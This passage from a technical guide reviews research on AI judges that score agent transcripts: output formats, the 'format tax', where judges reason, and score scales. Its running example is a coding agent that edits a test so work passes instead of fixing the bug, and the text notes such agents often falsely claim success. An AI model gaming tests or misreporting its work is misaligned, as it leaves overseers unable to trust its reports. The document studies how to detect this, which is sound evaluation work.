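Patel and colleagues go further in *GIM*, writing that structured output removes parsing failures, which is well supported, and also reduces position bias and verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers). For the second claim they cite a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. Ayyagari describes what appears to be the same paper as demonstrating position bias and proposing to counter it by swapping the order of the answers, which changes what the judge reads rather than the format of its verdict.

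The formula for masking also gives no reason to expect less bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the judge gives "A", the first answer, a probability of 0.54 and "B" a probability of 0.36, with 0.10 on invalid tokens. Because both verdicts are valid, the software divides both probabilities by 0.90, which gives 0.60 and 0.40. The judge still prefers the first answer by a ratio of 1.5 to 1. A preference for long answers would remain for the same reason.

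A schema could still reduce bias indirectly. If it requires an explanation or a separate score for each criterion, the judge writes different text before its verdict, which may change the probability of each verdict. But a prompt could include the same requirement without a schema. *Inside the Unfair Judge* found bias in single-integer scores, so a restricted format alone doesn't guarantee an unbiased judge.

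*GIM* may well have less position and length bias for reasons that would apply whether its judges replied in JSON or in prose. Its judges score one answer at a time, so they can't favour an answer for coming first or second. Many of its criteria are also narrow, such as whether an answer "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters", which leaves little room to reward length.

A shared output format does not remove other systematic differences between judges. In the benchmark, five judges scored the same answers with the same schema, and their average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. Patel and colleagues correct for this by estimating how lenient each judge is and adjusting its scores.

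## Whether a fixed format weakens the judge's reasoning

A fixed format makes a judge's score easy to read, but it could also make the score less accurate. The judge has to work through the transcript and write valid JSON in the same output, and it may do the first job less thoroughly. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the format tax. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define it as a subtraction:

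format tax = accuracy in free text − accuracy in the required format

If a model solves 80% of a set of problems in free text and 74% in JSON, the tax is 6 percentage points. A negative tax means the format helped.

Tam and colleagues made the first widely cited case that fixed formats weaken a model's reasoning in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). According to Fan's summary in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), telling models to answer in JSON, XML or YAML (three formats for structured data) made their reasoning significantly worse, and stricter formats did more damage. The company dottxt, which develops the Outlines tool, replied that the paper compared constrained and unconstrained output unfairly.

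Comparisons between free-text and JSON prompts can easily be unfair. If the free-text prompt tells a model to think step by step and the JSON prompt asks only for an answer, the JSON answers will probably be worse, but because of the missing steps rather than the JSON format. Several studies from 2026 try to separate these causes, and they reach different conclusions about where the loss comes from.

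### Losses from the request alone

Lee and colleagues tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and compared free text with four formats, including JSON. Six had 3 to 32 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other four were commercial.

For the open-weight models, the researchers first requested a format in the prompt without enforcing it. They then kept the same prompt and turned on schema-constrained decoding. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with the request alone and 55.7% with enforcement added, so the request accounted for most of the loss. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it with the request alone.

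One likely reason is that models write less when they have to follow a format. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. The schema for the discount case limits the explanation to one or two sentences. If the judge can reason only in that field, the schema forces the same kind of shortening.

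The newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked to use a fixed format. Compared with free text, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.2 points higher on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each scored 2.5 points higher. GPT-5 nano, an older model, lost 5.2 points. The good results also depended on which format was used. When the researchers enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on the mathematics problems, often writing a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. When they enforced JSON, it gained 2 points. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model only for JSON, which is a good reason to use JSON for a judge.

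### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in another study

In Fan's tests on 100 of the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, Haiku's accuracy fell from 88.7% with step-by-step text to 52.5% with JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, was almost unaffected, scoring 89.3% with text and 88.7% with JSON.

Two details of the set-up explain most of Haiku's drop. Fan's prompt described a long schema, with fields for the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of every step. It also came with a limit of 2,048 output tokens. Haiku hit that limit in 49% of its JSON answers, and 45 of the 49 incomplete answers were wrong. Raising the limit recovered most of the loss:

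| Output from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Token limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step text | 2,048 | 88.7% |
| Long schema | 2,048 | 52.5% |
| Long schema | 4,096 | 81.7% |
| Long schema | 8,192 | 84.0% |

Haiku scored 90.3% with a light schema that had a single field for reasoning, compared with 86.0% for free text in the same batch. Lee and colleagues had also used a simple schema, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Both studies therefore indicate that Haiku can reason well in JSON if the schema is short and the output limit is generous.

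The token limit doesn't explain everything. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the long schema even though it never reached the limit, and raising the limit barely helped. Fan's explanation is that solving a problem and tracking a complicated format compete for the same limited capacity. The evidence fits this, but nobody outside the companies that make these models can inspect them to confirm it.

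Letting the models reason first recovered most of the lost accuracy. When Fan told them to solve the problem in ordinary text and then convert the solution to JSON, Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for free text in that batch. Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss, and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%.

Schemas with no room for reasoning can be worse than complicated ones. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text, 58.7% with the light schema and 17.0% when the JSON contained only the answer. A forced tool call had a similar effect on GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model filled in the arguments right away, and its median output fell from 752 tokens to 328. When the call was optional, the model used the tool in 8 of 100 cases and scored 57%. A judge could lose accuracy in the same way if its `submit_scores` tool has no argument for an explanation.

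Two later repeats cast doubt on Fan's finding that Sonnet is unaffected. In the original comparison of schemas, Sonnet scored 93% with the long one, but the repeats gave 60% and 63%, while its other results stayed the same. Fan blames a change in the provider's service, which is possible but hard to check. Claude Opus 4.7 also dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, though the difference was not statistically significant.

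### A proof that masking can't lower accuracy

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, blocking invalid tokens can't make a correct answer less likely, because of the way masking rescales probabilities.

Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning the model has already written, and y\* the one correct output, a sequence of T tokens. Without masking, the probability of y\* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. With masking, the software divides each of those probabilities by Z_t, the total probability of all the tokens that the grammar allows at step t. The new probability is therefore

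P_masked(y\* | x, R) = P(y\* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z_t is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1. Dividing by the Z_t values never makes the result smaller, and makes it larger whenever the model had put some probability on a blocked token along the way.

In the discount case, the correct score for task completion is 1. Suppose that after reasoning, the judge begins its JSON properly with probability 0.9 and otherwise writes prose. If it begins the JSON properly, it then writes "1" with probability 0.5, and the allowed scores together have probability 0.8. Without masking, the chance of a correct and readable score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With masking, it is 0.45 / (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.625.

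Part of this gain comes from the definition of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in an unreadable form as wrong, so making correct answers readable raises measured accuracy. Masking also makes readable wrong scores more likely. If the judge would have written "2" with probability 0.2, masking raises the chance of that score from 0.18 to 0.25.

The proof has three main conditions, and a judge doesn't always meet them:

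- **The prompt stays the same.** This holds if a developer already asks for JSON and is deciding whether to enforce it. It doesn't hold when the choice is between a judge that writes prose and one that fills in a schema, because those two need different instructions.
- **The reasoning stays the same.** This holds if the judge reasons before the schema applies, either in hidden reasoning or in an earlier call. It can fail if the reasoning goes into an explanation field, because masking then affects the explanation as well. For example, a judge might open a quotation from the agent's report with a plain quotation mark. In JSON that mark ends the field, so the grammar would push the judge on to the score in the middle of its explanation.
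- **The schema allows the correct answer.** A list from 1 to 5 excludes 3.5, and without `null` it excludes "cannot tell". The exact text also matters. If the grammar permits only one order of fields or one style of spacing, it can block outputs that a person would accept as correct.

The proof also takes a complete output for granted, which a length limit may prevent.

Experiments with eleven open-weight models support the result where its conditions hold. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. The researchers kept the reasoning fixed and had a second model extract the answer from it, with or without constraints. The constraints raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for reasoning by Qwen3 1.7B, and from 86.8% to 89.9% for reasoning by Qwen3.5 9B.

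Most of the benefit came from ruling out impossible answers, such as those without exactly four letters. These restrictions added up to 17.4 points. A judge's list of allowed scores is the same kind of restriction but probably helps less, since knowing that a score lies between 1 and 5 does little to help the judge decide which score the agent deserves.

Constraining the reasoning itself had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped with mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on AIME 2026 by 6.6 points.

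### Losses from enforcement

Two other studies found large losses that appeared only when the software enforced the format. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5% of the entries right when Ray requested JSON in the prompt, but only 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. Every output was valid in both conditions. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the length of the meeting. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

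This result means that at least one of the proof's conditions wasn't met, not that the proof is wrong. For example, the enforced grammar may have allowed fewer outputs than the validity check. A checker normally ignores the order and spacing of JSON fields, but a grammar may fix both and so push a small model into a pattern it handles badly.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, separated the request from the enforcement, as Lee and colleagues had done, and reached the opposite conclusion about which one matters. Three open-weight models solved 200 grade-school mathematics problems, with five runs per condition:

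| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

For two of the models, the request improved accuracy, and enforcement then removed some of the gain. The 25.3-point loss was for Llama 3.1 8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. Both studies tested Qwen3 8B. On the harder competition problems, Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points on average, and that the loss was 15.6 points with enforcement. So the request can help a model on easy problems but hurt it on hard ones, and enforcement can add a substantial further loss.

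A model that is only asked for JSON can still write out its reasoning before the opening brace, but a strict grammar prevents this. Verma's experiment doesn't establish whether this happened to Llama. If it did, Llama's loss also came from missing reasoning, and the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

Verma also reports that Qwen3 8B scored 27.2% in free text in a first run, compared with its usual level of about 92%. Hidden reasoning was switched on and had used up the output limit before the model could answer. Anyone measuring a format tax should therefore check how many outputs hit the limit before attributing a difference in scores to the format.

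These studies suggest that a fixed format weakens reasoning mostly in small or older models, with long schemas, or when the output leaves too little room to reason. For a strong current model with a short schema, the effect is probably close to zero. Similarly, an analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026), which Fan cites, found no causal effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### Evidence from judges

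All of these experiments measured how well models solve problems or carry out requests, not how well they judge. Some judging probably needs less reasoning. To score the discount case, a judge has to notice that entry 4 changes the test and that no entry changes `pricing.py`. But a judge that has to check an agent's tax calculation is solving a mathematics problem, and a fixed format may well weaken its reasoning in the same way.

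The effect of a fixed format may depend a lot on the task. In Fan's single run with 100 questions per subject, JSON raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points on law and lowered it by 13 points on physics. According to Fan, the fields made the model go through the legal options one by one, while physics needed a continuous derivation. Scoring work against separate criteria seems more like answering the law questions.

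Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges that give no reasons. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counts as inconsistent if swapping the answers doesn't reverse the verdict. The usual prompt asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict, and a second version asked for the verdict alone.

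Most judges became less consistent when they did not write explanations. The effect varied most on a harder set of comparisons, in which all six answers came from the same model. There, Qwen3 30B became 52% less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved slightly. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges depend more on writing out their reasons.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is slightly mixed. With explanations, Qwen3 30B was inconsistent on 41.3% of the hard pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 46.7%, so the supposedly weaker judge was more consistent to begin with.

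Consistency also shows only that a judge is reliable, not that its verdicts are valid. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent, and ties became much more common when Yorke asked for the label alone. Across thirteen judges, the more consistent ones tended to make fewer errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89), but that result compares different judges, not the same judge with and without an explanation.

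A developer who wants to isolate the effect of the explanation should change only the lines of the prompt that ask for it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a pair of prompts for scoring from 1 to 9. Both list the same qualities to judge, such as accuracy and depth, but only one asks for a short explanation before the score.

There is less evidence on hidden reasoning in judges. Feng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort and found it slightly more consistent at high effort than at low. In *AJ-Bench*, by contrast, GPT-5 mini judged best at medium effort. Some hidden reasoning seems to help, but the highest setting isn't always worth the extra compute.

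### The order of the explanation and the score

If reasoning improves a score, the judge should write its explanation first, because the explanation can affect only a score that comes after it. In the most direct test of this order, which had a surprising result, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether answers to medical and scientific questions met individual criteria. Their paper, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared judges that explained before the verdict, explained after it, or gave only a verdict.

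The researchers used the two judges' verdicts as rewards to train two small models, then had gpt-oss-120b grade the trained models on four test sets, for 16 comparisons in all. Putting the verdict first gave the best result in 12 of them, counting two ties. This order was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons with Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, but in only four of eight with the larger gpt-oss-20b. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.261 against 0.260.

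Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate explanation and then give the wrong verdict because of it. This would also explain why the order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b. That model normally reasons before its visible output, so even a verdict in the first field comes after some reasoning.

Better training results don't prove that the verdicts were more accurate. In a separate check of accuracy, the order with the verdict first did best in five of eight settings. The correct answers for this check came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people.

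The change in the type of error matters more for agents. Judges that gave the verdict first were more lenient than those that explained first. They recognised more of the criteria that an answer met but missed more of the failures. This makes them poorly suited to judging coding agents, whose false claims are mostly claims of success.

The study is a good reason to test both orders with a small judge and narrow criteria, but not to put the score first when the judge must work through a long transcript without hidden reasoning. That judge would have to choose a number before writing any analysis, much as GPT-4o had to when the schema held only an answer.

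### Choosing where the judge reasons

A developer can give the judge room to reason in three ways:

| Set-up | Extra cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation field, then the score | The tokens in the explanation | A short field leaves too little room to reason |
| Hidden reasoning, then the score | The hidden tokens, which can be many | The reasoning uses up the output limit, or the developer can't read it |
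| A free-text assessment, then a second call that fills in the schema | A second call and a longer wait | The second model misreads the assessment |

An explanation field is the cheapest option and the easiest to inspect. It suits a strong judge with a short transcript or a narrow question. Fan's results suggest keeping the schema small and the token limit high. Putting all the reasons in one field is safer than splitting them into separate fields for the task, evidence, method and check.

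Hidden reasoning removes most of the conflict between thinking and formatting, because the judge does most of its analysis before the schema applies. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, hidden reasoning significantly improved formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, but made them significantly worse in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. A short explanation field adds few tokens and is still useful when the developer can't read the hidden reasoning.

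In the same experiments, the safer remedy was to answer in free text and reformat the answer in a second call. This significantly improved scores in 42 of the 72 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average, and lowered them in two. Fan also found that GPT-4o-mini scored 59% when it reasoned in one turn and submitted its answer through a tool in the next, close to its 60% in free text.

Lee and colleagues warn that two calls roughly double the number of tokens, but the increase can be much smaller when judging agents, because the second call only has to read the assessment, not the transcript. If the transcript has 40,000 tokens and the assessment has 500, a second call with 200 tokens of instructions adds less than 2% to the input. The second call's schema should include `null` for assessments with no clear score.

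For a strong current judge, the best default is probably hidden reasoning at a moderate level, followed by a short explanation and the score in a small schema. Two calls make more sense for a judge without hidden reasoning, or for one that does clearly worse in JSON than in prose on the developer's own transcripts.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A judge's explanation may not describe what produced its score. A judge that gives reports higher scores for being long might call a report "thorough" without mentioning its length. If the judge writes the explanation after the score, the explanation can't have influenced the score.

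Checking that the explanation agrees with the verdict doesn't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to judge whether each explanation supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, the explanations matched the verdicts more often when the verdict came first. One would expect this if the judge writes its explanation to fit a verdict it has already given, so close agreement may show only that the judge is good at justifying its verdicts.

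Explanations are still useful if they cite evidence. When a judge writes that entry 4 changes the test, a developer can check entry 4, whether or not that entry caused the score.

A developer can also test whether the judge's stated reason produced the score by changing the transcript. In the discount case, the developer could replace entry 4 with a correct edit to `pricing.py` and adjust the later entries to match. The score for task completion should then rise from 1 to 5. In a separate test, the developer could keep entry 4 and make the final report twice as long without adding any facts. If the score rises and the explanation still mentions only entry 4, the stated reason is at best incomplete.

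## What scale the judge should score on

In the schema for the discount case, a task completion score of 1 means "not done" and 5 means "fully done", but 2, 3 and 4 have no definition. A judge that returns 4 has presumably found good work with a flaw, but the developer can't tell which flaws lower the score by a point. The scale determines how a developer can use the scores and affects how high they are.

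### What a 4 means

Pass/fail verdicts are the easiest scores to interpret because, with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0, their average is the share of runs that passed. If a judge passes 57 of 100 runs, the average is 0.57.

A true quantity has a unit, so a difference of a given size means the same thing anywhere on the scale. In the discount case, the shop charges 9.00 too little for one basket. An error of 18.00 would be twice as large, and the average error over many baskets is meaningful.

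Most judges' scores are ordered categories. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may be worth more or less than the step from 4 to 5. Suppose agent A scores 3 on both of its tasks, while agent B scores 1 and 5. Both average 3, but whether they are equally good depends on the value of partly finished work:

| Value of partly finished work | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | A's average | B's average |
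|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step counts equally | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| It is nearly useless | 0 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| It is almost as good as finished work | 0 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 50 |

All three rows keep the categories in the same order, but each gives a different answer. A score from 0 to 100 has the same problem unless someone defines what one point is worth.

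Averaging ordered categories makes sense if the developer is willing to treat the steps between them as equal, or if unequal steps would lead to the same conclusion. The developer can check the second condition by computing the share of each agent's runs that score at or above each level. If A's share is at least as high as B's at every level, A's average will be at least as high as B's for any values that keep the order. If A's share is higher at some levels and lower at others, as it is here, reporting how many runs fell at each level is safer.

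Software often hides these choices. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit whose judges can use four kinds of scale, all converted to a range from 0 to 1. One scale records "incorrect", "uncertain" and "correct" as 0, 0.5 and 1. An average of 0.5 over ten answers could mean that the judge marked all ten "uncertain", or that it marked five "correct" and five "incorrect". The toolkit can also average the scores of several judges that use different scales, which assumes that scores become comparable once they share a range.

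### Thirteen scales for the same answers

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. GPT-5 mini answered 2,284 tasks from six benchmarks and then scored its own answers on thirteen scales. The judge's prompt asked for a single number, and only the minimum and maximum changed between scales. Six scales started at 0, with maximums from 1 to 1,000. The other seven were less conventional, such as 3 to 15, −5 to 2, and 0.74 to 1.48.

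To compare the results, the researchers converted every raw score to a normalised score from 0 to 100:

normalised score = (raw score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100

When scores are normalised to a range of 0 to 100, a 4 becomes 80 if the original scale runs from 0 to 5 and 75 if it runs from 1 to 5, so "4 out of 5" is ambiguous. The researchers used the 0–5 scale as their reference and counted how often an answer's normalised score on another scale differed from its normalised score on the reference scale by more than 10 points.

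This happened in 14.2% of the matched scores, and 5.7% differed by more than 20 points. Unusual scales were the worst, with 24.0% of scores moving by more than 10 points on the scale from 0.74 to 1.48. But the counts for familiar scales still come to about 10% for 0–10 and 11% for 0–100. These are some of the results for MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and for Arena-Hard:

| Scale | MATH-500 average | Arena-Hard average | MATH-500 scores that moved | Arena-Hard scores that moved |
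|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | Reference | Reference |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| −5 to 2 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 9.0% | 23.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 8.8% | 28.8% |

Some of this movement may be noise between runs, which can occur even at the temperature of 0 used here. The researchers didn't score the answers twice on the same scale to measure it. But noise alone would not explain why two of the scales moved so many more Arena-Hard scores than the others.

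Scores were more sensitive on tasks that call for judgement. After adding two benchmarks of open-ended requests and writing, Kim and colleagues found that an average of 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on four judgement-heavy benchmarks, compared with 11.8% on four whose answers are easier to verify. But the two groups overlapped. Only 9.9% of scores moved that much on Arena-Hard, a judgement-heavy benchmark, compared with 14.6% on the AIME mathematics problems. Perhaps the Arena-Hard scores were so close to the top of every scale that most had little room to move.

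The language of the judge's prompt also affects its scores. When the judge received Korean instructions for the same English answers, the share of scores that moved on the 0.74–1.48 scale rose from 19.4% to 47.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

The models' ranking was much more stable than their scores. When GPT-5 mini judged answers from eight models on six of the scales, the ranking never changed on either MATH-500 or Arena-Hard. A developer who wants to know which of two agents is better can therefore use almost any sensible scale, as long as it is the same for both.

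Comparing scores from different scales can reverse a ranking. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o mini beat Google's small Gemma 3 12B model by 71.3 to 69.3 on the 0–5 scale and by 67.2 to 65.4 on the 0–10 scale. Comparing GPT-4o mini's 67.2 with Gemma's 69.3 would wrongly rank Gemma first. The scale can also change whether a model meets a fixed pass mark. If the mark were 70 out of 100, GPT-4o mini would pass on the 0–5 scale and fail on the 0–10 scale.

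### Why judges write 7.0 when the top score is 7.2

Judges seem to prefer certain familiar numbers, even when the scale makes those numbers a poor choice. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5 mini gave a score of 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It looks like a top mark, but it normalises to

(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) × 100 = 0.8 / 1.0 × 100 = 80

On an equally wide scale from 6.0 to 7.0, the same 7.0 normalises to 100. The table below shows the most common raw score on each of four scales. The last column shows the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–100 scale.

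| Scale | Most common score | Share of all scores | Normalised | Scores that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 | 12.4% |

An odd maximum doesn't always distort scores. On the scale from 3.33 to 4.07, the judge gave the exact maximum more often than any other score. If it had written 4.00 instead, the normalised score would have been 90.5 out of 100. The distortion is greatest when the judge replaces the maximum with a familiar number well below it.

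This account describes the pattern but doesn't fully explain it. It isn't obvious why 4.6 should be more familiar than 4.7, and Kim and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear. They also report that stronger judges were generally less affected.

A milder form of the problem with the 6.2 to 7.2 scale may also affect ordinary scales. The average on Arena-Hard was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on the 0–10 and 0–100 scales. A judge that detects a small flaw in an answer can give it 9 out of 10 or 95 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, the next whole number below the top is 4, equivalent to 80 out of 100, so the judge may give the answer a 5 despite the flaw.

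### Defining the levels in words

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every allowed score, from 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to use the maximum for a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum for a completely incorrect one, and values in between for partly correct answers. The table gives the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed from the 0–5 scores by more than 10 points:

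| Benchmark | Original prompt | Allowed scores listed | Top and bottom defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Defining the top score almost solved the problem for mathematics, but most of it remained for Arena-Hard. The judge gave the maximum to 95.4% of the MATH-500 answers and only 24.2% of the Arena-Hard answers. A likely reason is that "fully correct" has a clear meaning for a mathematics answer, while for an open-ended request the judge still has to decide what a perfect answer would be. The lower Arena-Hard share isn't necessarily a mistake, since the 0–5 scores may themselves be too generous.

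Listing the allowed scores helped less. An `enum` in the schema can stop a judge from returning 7.3, but it doesn't define the difference between a 7.0 and a 7.2.

For the discount case, a developer could describe all five levels of task completion:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | The shop still charges the wrong price, and the agent has not found the cause |
| 2 | The shop still charges the wrong price, but the agent has correctly identified the cause |
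| 3 | The price is right for some baskets with a discount but wrong for others |
| 4 | The price is right for every basket with a discount, but the fix has broken something else |
| 5 | The price is right for every basket with a discount, and everything else works as before |

A score of 4 now has a definite meaning, and a developer who disagrees with that score can point to a basket or a broken feature. The agent in the original transcript gets a 1 because it showed no sign of knowing where the bug was.

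Describing the levels doesn't make the steps between them equal. In this table, the step from 2 to 3 is the first that changes what any customer pays, so a developer may value it more than the step from 1 to 2. Writing the descriptions also shows when a scale mixes different qualities. Level 4 combines a complete repair with damage elsewhere, and some developers would prefer a partial repair that breaks nothing. Scoring repair and damage as separate rubric items is better than arguing about the order of the levels.

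In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), changing either the order of the scale's levels in the prompt or their labels shifted the judges' scores somewhat. The overall distribution of scores stayed much the same, except for the small Qwen3 8B. A developer should use the same order and labels throughout.

Kim and colleagues used no level descriptions in their main experiment, and they leave open whether scores based on a rubric would move as much. Their figures may therefore overstate the problem for a judge with five well-described levels.

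### Scores that bunch together

A judge may use only a small part of its scale. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5 mini gave 78.9% of the answers the maximum score. Some of those scores were deserved, since the answers came from a capable model that could solve many of the problems. But when most answers get the maximum, the scores can't distinguish good work from excellent work.

Training may be one reason judges' scores cluster. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The models rated translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. The base models' scores varied widely, while the assistants' scores clustered around 8 for most languages, even where human ratings followed a different pattern.

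The models whose scores clustered more tightly tended to agree less with human ratings. Still, the assistants were usually better judges than the base models, whose varied scores may have been partly random. Spreading out the scores afterwards didn't reliably help. For English–German translation, a statistical correction removed most of the clustering in Mistral 7B's scores, but their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

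Other judges avoid the extremes of the scale, according to several studies cited in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026). *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found one judge that favoured a score of 4. Judges probably don't all favour the same score, so a developer has to check the distribution of scores for each judge and task.

Bunching is most harmful around a pass mark. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used Qwen2.5 72B to judge 2,100 responses from a model that had learned harmful behaviour. The judge rated how well each response matched human values, from 0 to 100, and a coherent response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30. The judge used only ten different scores, all multiples of five, and gave more than four fifths of the responses either 20 or 30. Whether a response counted as misaligned therefore depended largely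 on which of those two scores it got. For that experiment, Nadaf compared average scores instead, because they were less fragile than the share of responses below 30.

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato et al., 2026) proposes measuring a judge's number preferences directly, by asking the model for random numbers on the scale and comparing the results with an even spread. If 30% of a model's random digits from 0 to 9 were 7s, instead of 10%, the correction for 7 would be 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. The method adds this to the model's logit for 7 (the raw value that the software converts into a probability), which cuts the odds of a 7 by about 18%. A possible weakness is that a model may favour different numbers when scoring than when choosing at random.

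A simpler check is to have the judge score work known to be bad, such as the original discount transcript. If the judge gives it a 4, the high scores elsewhere are weak evidence of quality. If the judge gives it a 1, the other agents may deserve their high scores, and the developer needs harder tasks to tell them apart.

### Which scale agrees best with people

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, with tasks ranging from rating the similarity of two sentences to judging chat answers. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group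 consistently scores higher than the other.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but its lead over 0–100 was small, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The 0–10 scale did best for chat answers. The type of task mattered far more than the scale. Agreement was high overall but weak on summaries and chat answers, which are more like most agents' reports than sentence-similarity tasks are.

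People and models in the experiment could also give fractions on every scale, so 3.7 out of 5 was as valid as 74 out of 100, and the experiment didn't strictly compare 6 levels with 101. The results show that the range of numbers affects agreement, but they don't show how many levels a judge can reliably tell apart. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without hidden reasoning.

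Sato and colleagues found no single best scale either. For English grammar corrections, three of their four models matched human ratings best, or tied for best, on a 1–5 scale, and the fourth, Qwen2 7B, did best on 0–9. For English–German translation, the best scale was different for several models, and most of the differences in correlation were only a few hundredths.

Neither study included pass/fail verdicts. Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts on individual criteria with ratings from 0 to 10, though their correct labels came from stronger models instead of people. Ratings were less accurate in all four settings with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but more accurate in three with the smaller Qwen2.5 3B. Ratings also produced fewer ties between answers, and models trained on them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. A finer scale can therefore be useful for ranking or training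 even if its individual scores are no more accurate.

This evidence favours pass/fail when the question has a definite answer, such as whether the agent edited `pricing.py`. When partial success is possible and useful, about five levels, each with a description, are a reasonable default. A judge using a 0–100 scale may agree with people almost as well, but the levels are much harder to describe, and the judge may use only ten of them.

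### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

A judge's single score discards information about how close it came to giving another one. Some providers return the probabilities of the possible tokens, and a developer can use them to calculate a weighted score:

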